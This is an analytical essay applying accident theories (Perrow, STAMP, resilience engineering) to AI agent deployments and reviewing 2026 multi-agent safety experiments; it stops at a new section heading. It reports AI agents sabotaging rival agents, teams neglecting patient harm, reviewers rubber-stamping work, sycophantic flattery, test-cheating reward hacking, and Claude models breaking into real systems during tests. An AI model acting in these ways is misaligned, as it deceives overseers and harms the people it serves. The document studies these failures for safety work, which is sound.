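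Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow and the high-reliability school both confuse reliability with safety. Both assume that accidents begin with failures, so they argue about redundancy, which Perrow distrusts and the high-reliability school recommends. Neither view accounts for component interaction accidents such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Perrow's formal definition of an accident also requires damage to the system, so it would exclude an event that killed hundreds of people without breaking any equipment. Leveson and colleagues would rather remove a hazard than add a backup, for example by using connectors that fit only the right socket.

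STAMP's proponents are right that Perrow gave design too little credit, but he did offer redesign as an alternative to abandoning a system, and he recommended the same looser coupling that they do. The remaining disagreement is about how much risk redesign can remove at a price people will pay.

The evidence for normal accident theory is inconclusive. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American refineries over five years and found a statistically significant relationship between their reliability and the resources available to them, a factor linked to coupling. This gives the theory some support, but a correlation within one industry falls well short of validating it, and the study measured reliability rather than safety. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* raises the more basic problem that no accident-free record can rule out an accident tomorrow.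 It would be easier to test the claim that, among systems with the same hazards, the more loosely coupled ones suffer smaller losses.

### Safety-II and the capacity to adapt

Resilience engineers look first at ordinary work. Erik Hollnagel, one of the school's founders, traces the term *resilience* in *Resilience Engineering* from the strength of timber to the ecologist Holling, who used it in 1973 for an ecosystem's ability to absorb changes and still exist. Hollnagel's Safety-II, the school's best-known programme, aims to make as many things as possible go right, whereas he describes existing practice, which he calls Safety-I, as an effort to make as few things as possible go wrong.

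The reasoning behind the slogan is that instructions never cover every situation, so people adjust. A nurse on a short-staffed ward changes the order of the rounds, and a mechanic without the usual tool finds another way to reach a bolt. These adjustments usually keep the work going. Occasionally they combine badly and someone is hurt, even though the people involved were working as they do when nothing goes wrong. Hollnagel therefore wants investigators to find out how the work normally succeeds before they ask how it failed, and managers to monitor variation in people's work without trying to eliminate it.

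David Woods, another founder, emphasises *adaptive capacity*, the ability to cope with events that the planners did not foresee. Provan, Woods and colleagues, in *Safety II professionals*, contrast managing safety by centralised control, which they identify with Safety-I, with managing it by guided adaptability. Guiding adaptation could mean keeping spare staff, giving staff authority to change a plan, and making sure they know the system well enough to do so sensibly. An accident record may reveal little about adaptive capacity, because a hospital with no reserves may still get through a quiet year without an accident.

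Leveson calls the systems approach Safety-III to contrast it with Hollnagel's Safety-I and Safety-II. She objects first that Safety-I is a caricature, arguing that no industry relies on reacting to accidents. Hospitals, for example, do not wait for patients to catch infections before sterilising instruments. Haavik supports her on this point, noting that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses the label Safety-I.

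Her second objection is that "going right" has no clear meaning. A chemical plant that meets its quota while poisoning its neighbours has had something go right, so more successes do not guarantee fewer losses. Resilience engineers could reply that only successes within safe limits count. But Haavik reports the criticism that defining those limits turns Safety-II back into Safety-I.

Leveson also distrusts lessons drawn from success. She describes a real case in which past success hid a danger. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, because the nurse had never given it in similar cases and no harm had followed. This operation was new to the hospital and did require the drug, but nobody had told the nurse, and everyone involved thought someone else was giving it. However, the case also offers some support for resilience engineering. An observer of an ordinary handover between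 doctor and nurse could have noticed that nobody mentioned the drug and asked what would happen when an operation needed it.

Leveson's most useful objection concerns what people need in order to adapt. They must be able to detect that something is wrong, get accurate information about the system in time to act, and have some means of intervening. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement. The highly trained operators tried to respond, but they had lost their instruments and the power to run essential equipment. Leveson therefore treats resilience as the whole system's ability to maintain the safety constraints when something unplanned happens.

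Hollnagel also argues that managers cannot prevent failures by constraining people's variability, because doing so would prevent good outcomes as well. Leveson offers the locked cockpit door as a counterexample. The lock keeps attackers out, though in the Germanwings crash of 2015 it let a suicidal copilot lock the captain out. She accepts the lock because attackers are the more likely danger.

Defenders of resilience engineering answer that every design is incomplete, because designers can supply gauges and controls only for the situations they imagine, and someone has to cope with the rest. Leveson partly agrees, accepting that resilience will always have limits because nobody can give operators unlimited information or means of control. The two sides differ over how much of a system's behaviour its designers can predict, and the answer may vary by technology. Engineers can predict an AI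 model less well than a relief valve, whose mechanism they know, because they choose the model's data and training method but do not write the rules by which it responds. A follower of Leveson could still constrain the model with permissions and interlocks that engineers do understand.

### Three kinds of advice on one deployment

Researchers in all three schools deny that one person or machine behaving well is enough to keep a system safe. A blog essay, *High reliability organizations* (2019), quotes Perrow's verdict on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". A high score on an alignment test would not persuade any of these researchers that an AI deployment was safe. They would want to examine what surrounded the model, and each school would then ask for different changes.

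Suppose an online shop wants an AI coding agent to repair its software, with permission to install changes and edit the customer database. A follower of Perrow would look for ways to add slack. The agent could work on a copy of the software, each change could reach only one customer in a hundred for the first hour, and the backups could be kept in an account that the agent can't open. If the software controlled something that could kill many people, and slack couldn't be added, they would advise against connecting the agent at all.

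An engineer using STAMP would begin with a loss, such as destroyed customer records, and turn it into the constraint that nothing may delete records unless a tested backup exists. A separate program would enforce the constraint whatever the agent proposed. The engineer would also check how that program determines whether a backup exists and how old its information might be.

Resilience engineers would watch how the shop's staff deal with faults today, including repairs that no manual describes. They would probably want people to keep fixing some faults by hand, so that someone knows the software well enough to take over when the agent's changes stop making sense. The high-reliability school might add a second agent to review the first one's work, but Perrow's doubts about redundancy apply here. Two agents that run on the same model may share a blind spot, and the staff may check less because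 they trust the reviewer.

The shop could follow much of this advice at once, but some of it conflicts. An hour's delay limits the damage from a bad change but also holds up an urgent repair. A strict rule against deletion may stop an engineer from clearing corrupted records in an emergency, but letting engineers override the rule creates a way around it. Manual repairs preserve skill but give up some of the savings that made the agent attractive. A strict rule should take priority when a loss is easy to foresee and impossible to reverse, such as deletion without a backup. Slack and skilled staff protect better against surprises, and each depends on the other, because a delay only helps if someone can use the time.

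### AI agents on Perrow's chart

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed AI on the chart as complex but not tightly coupled, because few products at the time linked several models together. Their example of growing complexity was machine translation. Older programs worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the result of each, whereas a modern one is a single network with no such checkpoints. They expected future AI to move toward the nuclear plant's corner of the chart as people connected models to one another and to other machines.

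They added two dimensions of their own. *Availability* matters because almost anyone can obtain a model, unlike a reactor, so failures can start in many places. *Incompleteness* means that a model works only up to some level of accuracy and may do badly on unfamiliar inputs. Their forecast about coupling has held up well, since agents now run commands on real systems and work in teams. They are less reliable on Chernobyl, which they describe as unfolding much as Perrow had outlined. Perrow denied that it was truly a system accident and attributed it to large, avoidable mistakes.

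A coding agent is complex wherever it works, because its response to a new input is hard to predict and a change in one file can break a distant program. How tightly coupled it is depends on how it is deployed. An agent that edits a separate copy of the code and waits for a person's review belongs near the university on Perrow's chart, but the same agent belongs near the nuclear plant if it is allowed to install its own changes and delete data.

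A trading agent that places its own orders starts closer to the complex, tightly coupled corner, where Perrow put financial systems. Its sales can lower a price, which can prompt other traders to sell, and completed trades are hard to reverse. An agent that only recommends trades for a person to consider at the end of the day is much more loosely coupled to the market.

Speed tightens the coupling further. Bianchi and colleagues point out that if people and models make errors at the same rate, the faster of the two makes more errors in the same time. Suppose a fault makes every order wrong, and someone notices after ten minutes. A person who places one order every two minutes will have placed five bad orders by then, while an agent that places 60 a minute will have placed 600. Making the agent stop for review after every 20 orders would limit the bad orders to 20 without changing the model,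 provided the reviewer can recognise the fault.

Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a car controlled partly by a language model should have a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation. By Leveson's three conditions, this would help only if the user had enough information to recognise a bad operation, enough time to think, and a way to refuse it. A trader asked to confirm 60 orders a minute, for example, can refuse an order but lacks the information and time to judge it.

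The placement of a particular deployment on the chart supports the prediction that the same mistake by the same model will do more harm where its effects spread faster than people can respond. "Coding agents" as a class have no single place on the chart, for the same reason that industries have none. The placement also yields no accident rate. Bianchi and colleagues placed AI by judgement, without a scale for either dimension, and Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, notes that critics had already faulted the theory for imprecise definitions and for lacking a way to quantify complexity.

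A company could test this by giving one agent the same tasks in two simulated workplaces, only one of which has a delay and an undo function, and comparing the losses. It would have to classify the workplaces before seeing the results, to avoid the circularity that Perrow admitted. If the losses were similar, coupling would have explained little. Smaller losses in the more loosely coupled workplace would give the company a reason to add slack, but would not prove that accidents in the other one were inevitable.

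The test also requires the company to know how tightly its system is coupled, and people misjudge this in both directions. Before 2000, many feared date errors in computers would set off failures around the world. Failures did occur, but they stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. The designers of the hacking tests in which Claude models broke into real systems underestimated the coupling. They believed the tests had no connection to the internet, so they would have classed the tests as loosely coupled.

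## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

In several experiments from 2026, researchers kept the model the same, changed the setup around it, and checked whether the outcomes became less safe. The most complete of these is *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), in which Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues gave the same work to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model.

### One agent against a team of nine

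One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and the instructions described a missed case as fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of the sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which to favour.

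The second task was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles out of 90, half of which were misinformation. The agents had to keep misinformation to 5 per cent of the list and reach five million views, although the misinformation tended to draw more views.

The single agent did the whole job, while in the team a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who shared a folder of files but could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. They scored safety as the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored than the single agent.

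| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. A developer who ran only one task could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether better models solve the problem, depending on which task it was.

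In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals for clients, some of whom wanted help with predatory lending or evading sanctions. Another model graded the ethics of the proposals. Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse than the single agent. There were also some gaps between teams and the single agent with Opus 4.7, and smaller ones with the other models.

"Less safe" in these experiments means that the teams made a different trade-off from the single agent. The sepsis teams missed more patients but spent less, and Srinivasan and colleagues treated the single agent's choice as correct. That standard is reasonable when a missed patient dies, but it would be harder to defend for some of the consulting jobs.

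### Why the teams missed more patients

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem for someone else. They had a model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than single agents to do each of these things. Many coders finished their own part without running the whole program, and some that saw the harm treated it as outside their task.

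Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Statistically adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the difference only from 12 points to 10, so diffusion of responsibility explains much of the sepsis gap but little of the news gap. Even the sepsis result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but not the behaviours, and something else may have made certain runs both more careful and safer.

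Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Reviewing each coder's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two newest models.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one coder became the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to change any file. This brought the teams back to the level of the single agent on the sepsis task. On the news task, it brought them within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The safety lead's role meets Leveson's three conditions for adapting to surprises.

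An earlier experiment suggests why review had so little effect. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In the consulting teams, other agents did not answer those that raised ethical concerns and stopped including them in emails.

### One agent for each person

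The agents in these teams shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people who need the same limited resource. They compared a coordinator, a single agent serving everyone, with a team in which each person has their own agent. Their 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to get their changes into a release, patients booking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placing a joint food order or booking a trip.

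Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, even when their agents could exchange messages. With Claude Opus 5, for example, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result on the computing budget and the team 30 per cent. The gap was smaller for the software release, where the coordinator achieved 92 per cent and the team 81 per cent. In the group orders and bookings, one person made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

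The causes varied. Many agents in the larger budget-sharing teams never acted. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that acted at all fell from 82 per cent in teams of four to 25 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the request nearly always went out to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases it did so before the message had entered its working context. In Leveson's terms, the agent acted on an out-of-date process model.

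The remedies also varied in how well they worked. Giving one lead agent the sole right to place the order worked no better than rerunning the failed attempts, though adding a lead did help with the computing budget. A program that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed attempts, compared with 46 per cent for a plain rerun.

At the clinic, many of Opus 5's agents had all the facts they needed but did not book the patient in time. Three extra instructions, including one never to pass an urgent patient to an alternative such as a waiting list, raised the team's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent. The coordinator had reached 84 per cent without those instructions.

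Paliskara and colleagues measured safety less directly than Srinivasan and colleagues did. An unfinished computing job is a poor result but seldom a loss in the safety engineer's sense, while a late appointment for an urgent patient could well lead to a loss. The coordinator also saw every request, so the comparison changed both the number of agents and what each agent knew.

### Changing one thing at a time

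Comparisons of a team with a single agent usually can't isolate the effect of the messages between agents, because a team also changes the roles, the information and the number of times the model runs. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) isolated the effect of one message. The earlier agents in a team did their work once, and Zhu then gave the last agent their real message, a neutral message in the same format, or no message. In teams of four, the last agent broke the policy in 21.4 per cent of risky cases with the real message, 5.0 per cent with the neutral one and 1.0 per cent with none.

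The message sometimes helped. In tasks that Zhu designed so that the last agent needed information from the others, the real message raised the rate of safe completion by 74 percentage points compared with sending no message. The effect depended heavily on whether the message recommended a safety check or immediate action.

Group results can change while the overall mix of individual choices stays nearly the same, so an auditor who only counts those choices could miss the change. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that chose where to send their jobs. Each agent's prompt included a number, which was either the same for the whole group or different for each member. With the model Sol, agents picked one of the options 160 times out of 216 when the number was the same and 158 times when the numbers differed.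 Yet none of the groups with a common number completed all eight jobs, while nine of the groups with different numbers did.

The views a group's agents start with can affect the view the group ends up with. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes groups of 50 agents that tended to follow the majority. Groups that started evenly split moved toward the view the model favoured on its own. When most agents started with the opposite view, nearly every group kept it.

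### Where the choice of model matters more

In other experiments, the choice of model mattered more. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three kinds of surrounding software. The set-up explained 0.5 per cent of the variation in the results. On average, a set-up with several agents lowered the safety score by less than one percentage point, while the five models that took all four benchmarks ranged from 67 to 81 per cent safe. This small average combines opposite effects, since the same set-up lowered scores by about 8 points on a test of social bias and raised them by 4 on a test of truthfulness. The benchmarks also consist of questions to answer, so agents have little chance to neglect a shared job.

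*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents, unaware of one another, each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Anthropic ran the same setup with different models. Agents on every model began to sabotage their rivals, but 98 per cent of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

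Shen and colleagues tested whether a newer model closes the safety gap between teams and single agents. Moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 nearly eliminated the gap on the consulting and sepsis tasks. On the news task, the newer model made teams and single agents safer by the same amount, so the gap stayed the same. They found no consistent gap for the GPT models they tested. Srinivasan and colleagues later found large gaps on sepsis in models newer than Opus 4.5, although they organised their teams differently.

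*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of how rules and models affect outcomes. Three agents each hold some resources and must together contribute a set amount. If they fall short, a rule determines which of them the game eliminates. Chen ran five rules with each of seven models, in 33,924 games. Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. But no rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for four of the other models.

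In a rough calculation, the model accounts for about 38 per cent of the variance among Chen's 35 averages (one for each model under each rule), and the rule accounts for 27 per cent. Another 34 per cent comes from the *interaction*, meaning that the effect of a rule depends on the model.

### Untrained teamwork or a limit of the model

The experiments support the composition claim, that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, but not the stronger claim in the title of *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology, Not on Model Scale or Alignment* (2026). Topology here means the pattern of who passes work to whom. One of the paper's own results suggests that scale does matter. Changing the order in which agents acted moved the outcome by 59 percentage points with a small model but by 21 with a much larger one. The paper argues that the larger model had a different weakness,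 because its agents copied one another's answers and corrected no errors.

A defender of component-level alignment could argue that developers have mostly trained models to work alone, and that teamwork is one more skill to train. The truces of Mythos 5 and the gains from three instructions at the clinic fit this view. An agent that needs only a reminder to act on what it knows could probably learn to do so without being reminded.

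Initiative would be harder to train. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that changes other agents' work uninvited can cause harm. A coder that finds a fault should perhaps report it if the team has a safety lead and fix it if the team has none. The right behaviour therefore depends on how the system is set up. Like the purchasing agents with a shared budget, a model may have no way to find this out, in which case training can't help.

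### An experiment that could separate the two explanations

Researchers could test the training explanation by making two versions of each of several models, one with extra teamwork training and one without. They would run every version alone, in a team with no messages, in a team with a chat, and in a team with a safety lead. The training would have to leave out some of these arrangements and some of the tasks. The researchers could then divide the variance in safety scores among the model, the training, the arrangement and their interactions.

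The variance shares alone would not settle the matter, because they depend on the task and on which options the researchers include. In Srinivasan and colleagues' data, the model explains 5 per cent of the variance on the sepsis task and the arrangement explains 16 per cent. On the news task, the model explains 24 per cent and the arrangement 6 per cent. Adding one very bad arrangement to an experiment would increase the arrangement's share without changing any model.

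A more informative test would be whether the extra training narrows the gap between a model's best and worst arrangements, including arrangements not used in training. If it did, and the models stayed safe in all of them, developers could reasonably treat teamwork as a property of the model. If the gap narrowed only in familiar arrangements, a company would still have to test the team it planned to use. If a gap remained even for well-trained models, the researchers could give every agent the same information and the authority to act on it. If the gap then disappeared, its cause would have been the agents' lack of information or authority in the original arrangements.

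## Flawed requirements in software accidents and in AI objectives

An agent in a team can do harm because nobody gave it the facts it needed. Leveson makes a similar claim about the people who write software. Her paper *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* attributes almost all software-related accidents to flawed requirements, the statements of what a program must do. The program did what its designers intended, but that was unsafe for the system as a whole. If she is right, checking a program against its requirements will miss most of the dangerous errors, because they are in the requirements.

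AI developers face a similar problem. If they train a model toward the wrong objective, the model can meet it perfectly and still cause a loss.

### How good the evidence is

A strict reading of Leveson's thesis is that the software met its written requirements but the requirements were wrong. A looser reading also covers cases in which someone misunderstood a requirement, left it out, or never passed it on. The available statistics fit the looser reading better.

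Leveson's main statistical support comes from two planetary probes, Voyager and Galileo. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined 387 software errors that engineers found when they tested the assembled systems. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each of these 209 errors, Lutz asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had caused it, and what flaw in the development process had made that mistake likely.

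In about half of the dangerous errors (52 per cent on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo), the program had the right function but did not behave as required. Lutz found that the human mistake behind such faults was usually a failure to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases a requirement was missing. These faults therefore seem to count less against Leveson than they would at first appear to. Faults at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, and seldom within one. Errors that posed no danger more often began later, in the design phase.

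The engineers caught these errors before launch, so none of them caused an accident. The stage at which the errors were found may also favour the thesis. Programmers tend to find simple coding slips when they test their own modules, so misunderstandings will make up a larger share of the errors that remain when the whole system is assembled.

HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, examines incidents in which industrial control systems went wrong. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* breaks down 34 of these incidents by primary cause. Inadequate specification caused 44 per cent, changes made after the system entered service 20 per cent, design and implementation 15 per cent, operation and maintenance 15 per cent, and installation 6 per cent.

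Specification is the largest category, but its 44 per cent share is only 15 of 34 incidents. These incidents are not a random sample, because the guide uses cases that show how obvious defects could have been prevented. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 29 to 61 per cent. The analysis also dates from 1995 and covers control systems in general, including their hardware.

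Leveson reviewed five spacecraft accidents from 1996 to 1999, and some fit the thesis better than others. The loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 fits well. Its main and backup guidance computers both shut down, as designed, when they met the same unexpected number, which came from a function the rocket did not need after takeoff. The loss of a Milstar satellite fits badly, because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in a data file. The Mars Climate Orbiter case is disputed. Its ground software supplied thruster data in English units, and the software's developers later said that the interface specification had called for metric units, in which case the requirement was right and the program violated it. Another account holds that nobody had specified the units. Leveson also complains that several official investigations did not examine why the software error was made, which makes the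 thesis hard to check even in the cases she reviewed.

A newer and larger collection, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, partly supports the thesis. It classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace. Extra code could have prevented 22 of them (40 per cent), a category that includes missing requirements and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Only ten (18 per cent) were traditional programming mistakes. The rest included bad data, mistaken commands and faulty logic. Prokop did not try to find root causes and calls these classifications subjective. For example, Prokop counts Ariane 5 as a programming error with no missing code, while Leveson blames errors of specification and design.

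These collections differ too much to average. In all of them, simple coding errors cause a minority of the problems, and a workshop reported by NASA (2013) also traced most of 130 root causes to poor understanding of requirements and design. "Almost all" is a stronger claim than any of them supports, but a developer who only checks code against its specification will still miss a large share of the problems.

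### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how a requirement in one document can be left out of another. The lander's software probably mistook a false signal from its unfolding legs for touchdown. JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, lost contact with the lander on 3 December 1999 as it turned to enter the Martian atmosphere. JPL expected this, but never regained contact. The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to infer the cause. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, Casani (2000) said that the review board he had chaired found "compelling evidence" of an early engine shutdown, but could not rule out other causes without flight data.

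JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) describes the likely sequence of events. The three legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface, while the lander still hung from its parachute. In tests, the magnetic sensors in the legs produced false signals that typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds.

The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two "touchdown" readings in a row as a landing. A false signal lasting 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two such readings, and one lasting between 10 and 20 milliseconds might, depending on when it began. The software then stored the result as "true" and did not clear it when the signal stopped.

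At 40 metres, a radar reading triggered the software to start acting on the touchdown sensors. The software first checked the sensors and marked any that was signalling touchdown at that height as broken. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed. But the software had already stored that signal as a landing, so it shut off the engines. The lander was descending at about 13 metres a second and would have hit the ground at about 22, roughly nine times the planned speed.

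The engineers had written a system-level requirement that should have prevented this. The software had to start sampling the sensors before entry, to keep the processor load constant, but must not use the data until 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40). When the engineers turned this into software requirements, they kept the early sampling but left out the ban on early use. They also left the ban out of the tests at every level.

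The original wording did not explain that the ban was there to guard against failed sensors and momentary signals, so a programmer or reviewer could not tell what the missing sentence was for. A leg test on 16 June 1997 revealed the false signals, but engineers did not consider them when they reviewed the code line by line two weeks later. The engineer responsible for the sensors was not at that meeting. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that the team did not repeat the full leg test after correcting some wiring.

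Whether the software met its requirements depends on which requirements document one uses. Leveson says it did, and that the engineers erred in allocating and tracing functions from the system to its parts. Casani told Congress that the software "was not properly implemented", which is also true if one judges it by the system-level document. Engineers fixed the problem for the next lander by adding one line of code that reset the stored result to "false".

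### Objectives that stand in for something else

An AI developer also has to turn a broad intention into something precise enough to use, usually a number that training raises or lowers. Part of the intention can be lost in that step, just as information was lost between the lander's two documents.

The best-known example is a health-care program used in the United States that gave patients risk scores to help decide who would get extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with medical records at a large hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the program automatically put patients forward for extra care, Black patients had about 26 per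 cent more chronic conditions than white patients.

The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients incurred lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so even accurate cost predictions were biased as a measure of need. Kroll and colleagues note that the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias and still did not see that their choice of proxy concealed it. This case fits even the strict reading of Leveson's thesis, because a more accurate model of cost would not have reduced the bias. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

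OpenAI encountered a less clear-cut case of the problem when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. Users soon found that the updated model praised and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI said that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after it finished releasing it.

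OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers. This was the company's own early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

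Adding a useful signal to an AI's training objective can make training favour behaviour that nobody chose. In a made-up example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the developer multiplies the click score by a weight *w* and adds it to the main score, the honest answer gets a total of 0.8 + 0.5*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9*w*. Training favours the flattering answer once *w* exceeds 0.5.

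The update passed OpenAI's standard evaluations, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good evaluation and trial results than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

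OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already said that they should not be sycophantic. As with the Mars lander, a sensible high-level requirement was missing from the tests. The people who had noticed something odd could not connect it to a rule that would have stopped the release. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when quantitative results were good.

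### Where the parallel breaks

The lander's investigators could find the missing requirement by comparing two documents. OpenAI's reward contained no written instruction to flatter, because the preference for flattery was spread across a very large number of clicks by people who were each judging one answer. An objective of this kind is closer to a body of evidence than to a requirement, and a developer has to run experiments to learn which behaviour it rewards.

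A deeper difference is that a programmer writes the lander's code, so a reviewer can read what it will do with a stored "true", whereas training adjusts a model until its behaviour scores well. Many different aims can produce the same good scores, so the model may learn something other than the objective, even if the objective is exactly right. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, or a failure of *inner alignment*. They use *outer alignment* for the question of whether the objective itself is right.

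Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a video game in which it earned a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward had been correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same score in every training level.

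The agent missed the coin much less often when the researchers placed it at random in even a small share of the training levels. This gives some support to the view that the training levels were at fault, and that a complete specification would have covered those levels too. But the researchers could make that repair only because they already knew which two aims to separate.

An experiment with a language model makes the reply harder to defend. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) gave a model programming tasks in which one of the supplied tests was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by cheating, for instance by recognising that test's input and returning the expected answer. The researchers included an instruction that encouraged the model to cheat. They then discarded every solution that cheated, deleted the instruction,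 and trained the model on the remaining solutions.

Every remaining example therefore paired an ordinary request with a program that did not cheat. The trained model nevertheless cheated more often than before training, even on tasks from the same source as the training set. Azarbal and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning that the model had written before each program. In that reasoning, the model had dwelt on passing the tests by cheating, and training reinforced the reasoning along with the programs.

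The experiment shows that a developer can check every final answer, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a model more inclined to cheat, which the check was meant to prevent. The set-up is artificial, since few developers would ask for cheating and then delete the request, and a higher rate of cheating does not show that the model had acquired cheating as a stable aim. A defender of requirements could also say that the researchers specified only half of the output, because they judged the programs and ignored the reasoning. Judging both might well have prevented the effect, but it might also teach a model to leave thoughts of cheating out of its written reasoning.

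### What requirements engineering can contribute

The engineers' advice also applies well to badly chosen objectives. Leveson wants specifications to record the reason for each requirement and to state what the software must not do, which standards and industry practice often discourage. A note explaining that thumbs-up clicks were a proxy for helpfulness would have given readers a reason to ask when the clicks might not reflect it. Lutz recommends identifying hazards early, telling developers and testers whenever a requirement changes, and letting people talk informally across teams even when teams have separate modules. The sensor engineer who missed the lander's code review had the kind of knowledge people share in such conversations.

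Engineers also trace each requirement to the tests that check it. A company could do this for a document like the Model Spec by listing the tests beside each rule and treating any rule without tests as a reason to delay a release. This takes little work, and it would have exposed the gap in both the lander's tests and OpenAI's. It would not have helped with the health-care program, because its developers had no rule about cost and need that they could have traced to a test.

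Requirements engineering helps less when the objective is correct but the model learns a different aim, though it does suggest ways to look for problems. Prokop points out that tests based only on requirements and existing code can't reveal missing code, and recommends testing with unusual conditions and randomised inputs. Moving the coin was a test of this kind. But such tests only show what happens in the situations sampled. An engineer could read the lander's code to work out what it would do in other situations, whereas nobody can yet read a large model's learned aims in that way. Tracing a rule to a passing test therefore shows that the model's behaviour complied with the rule in that test, but not what aim produced the behaviour.

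After the lander's loss, NASA advised running tests again when hardware or software changes. That advice applies even more strongly to AI models. An engineer who changes one line of a program can often show which functions it affects and retest those, but a developer who retrains a model with the same written rules and a slightly different mix of rewards has no comparable way to tell which earlier test results still hold.

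## Deriving safety constraints, and whether general-purpose AI permits it

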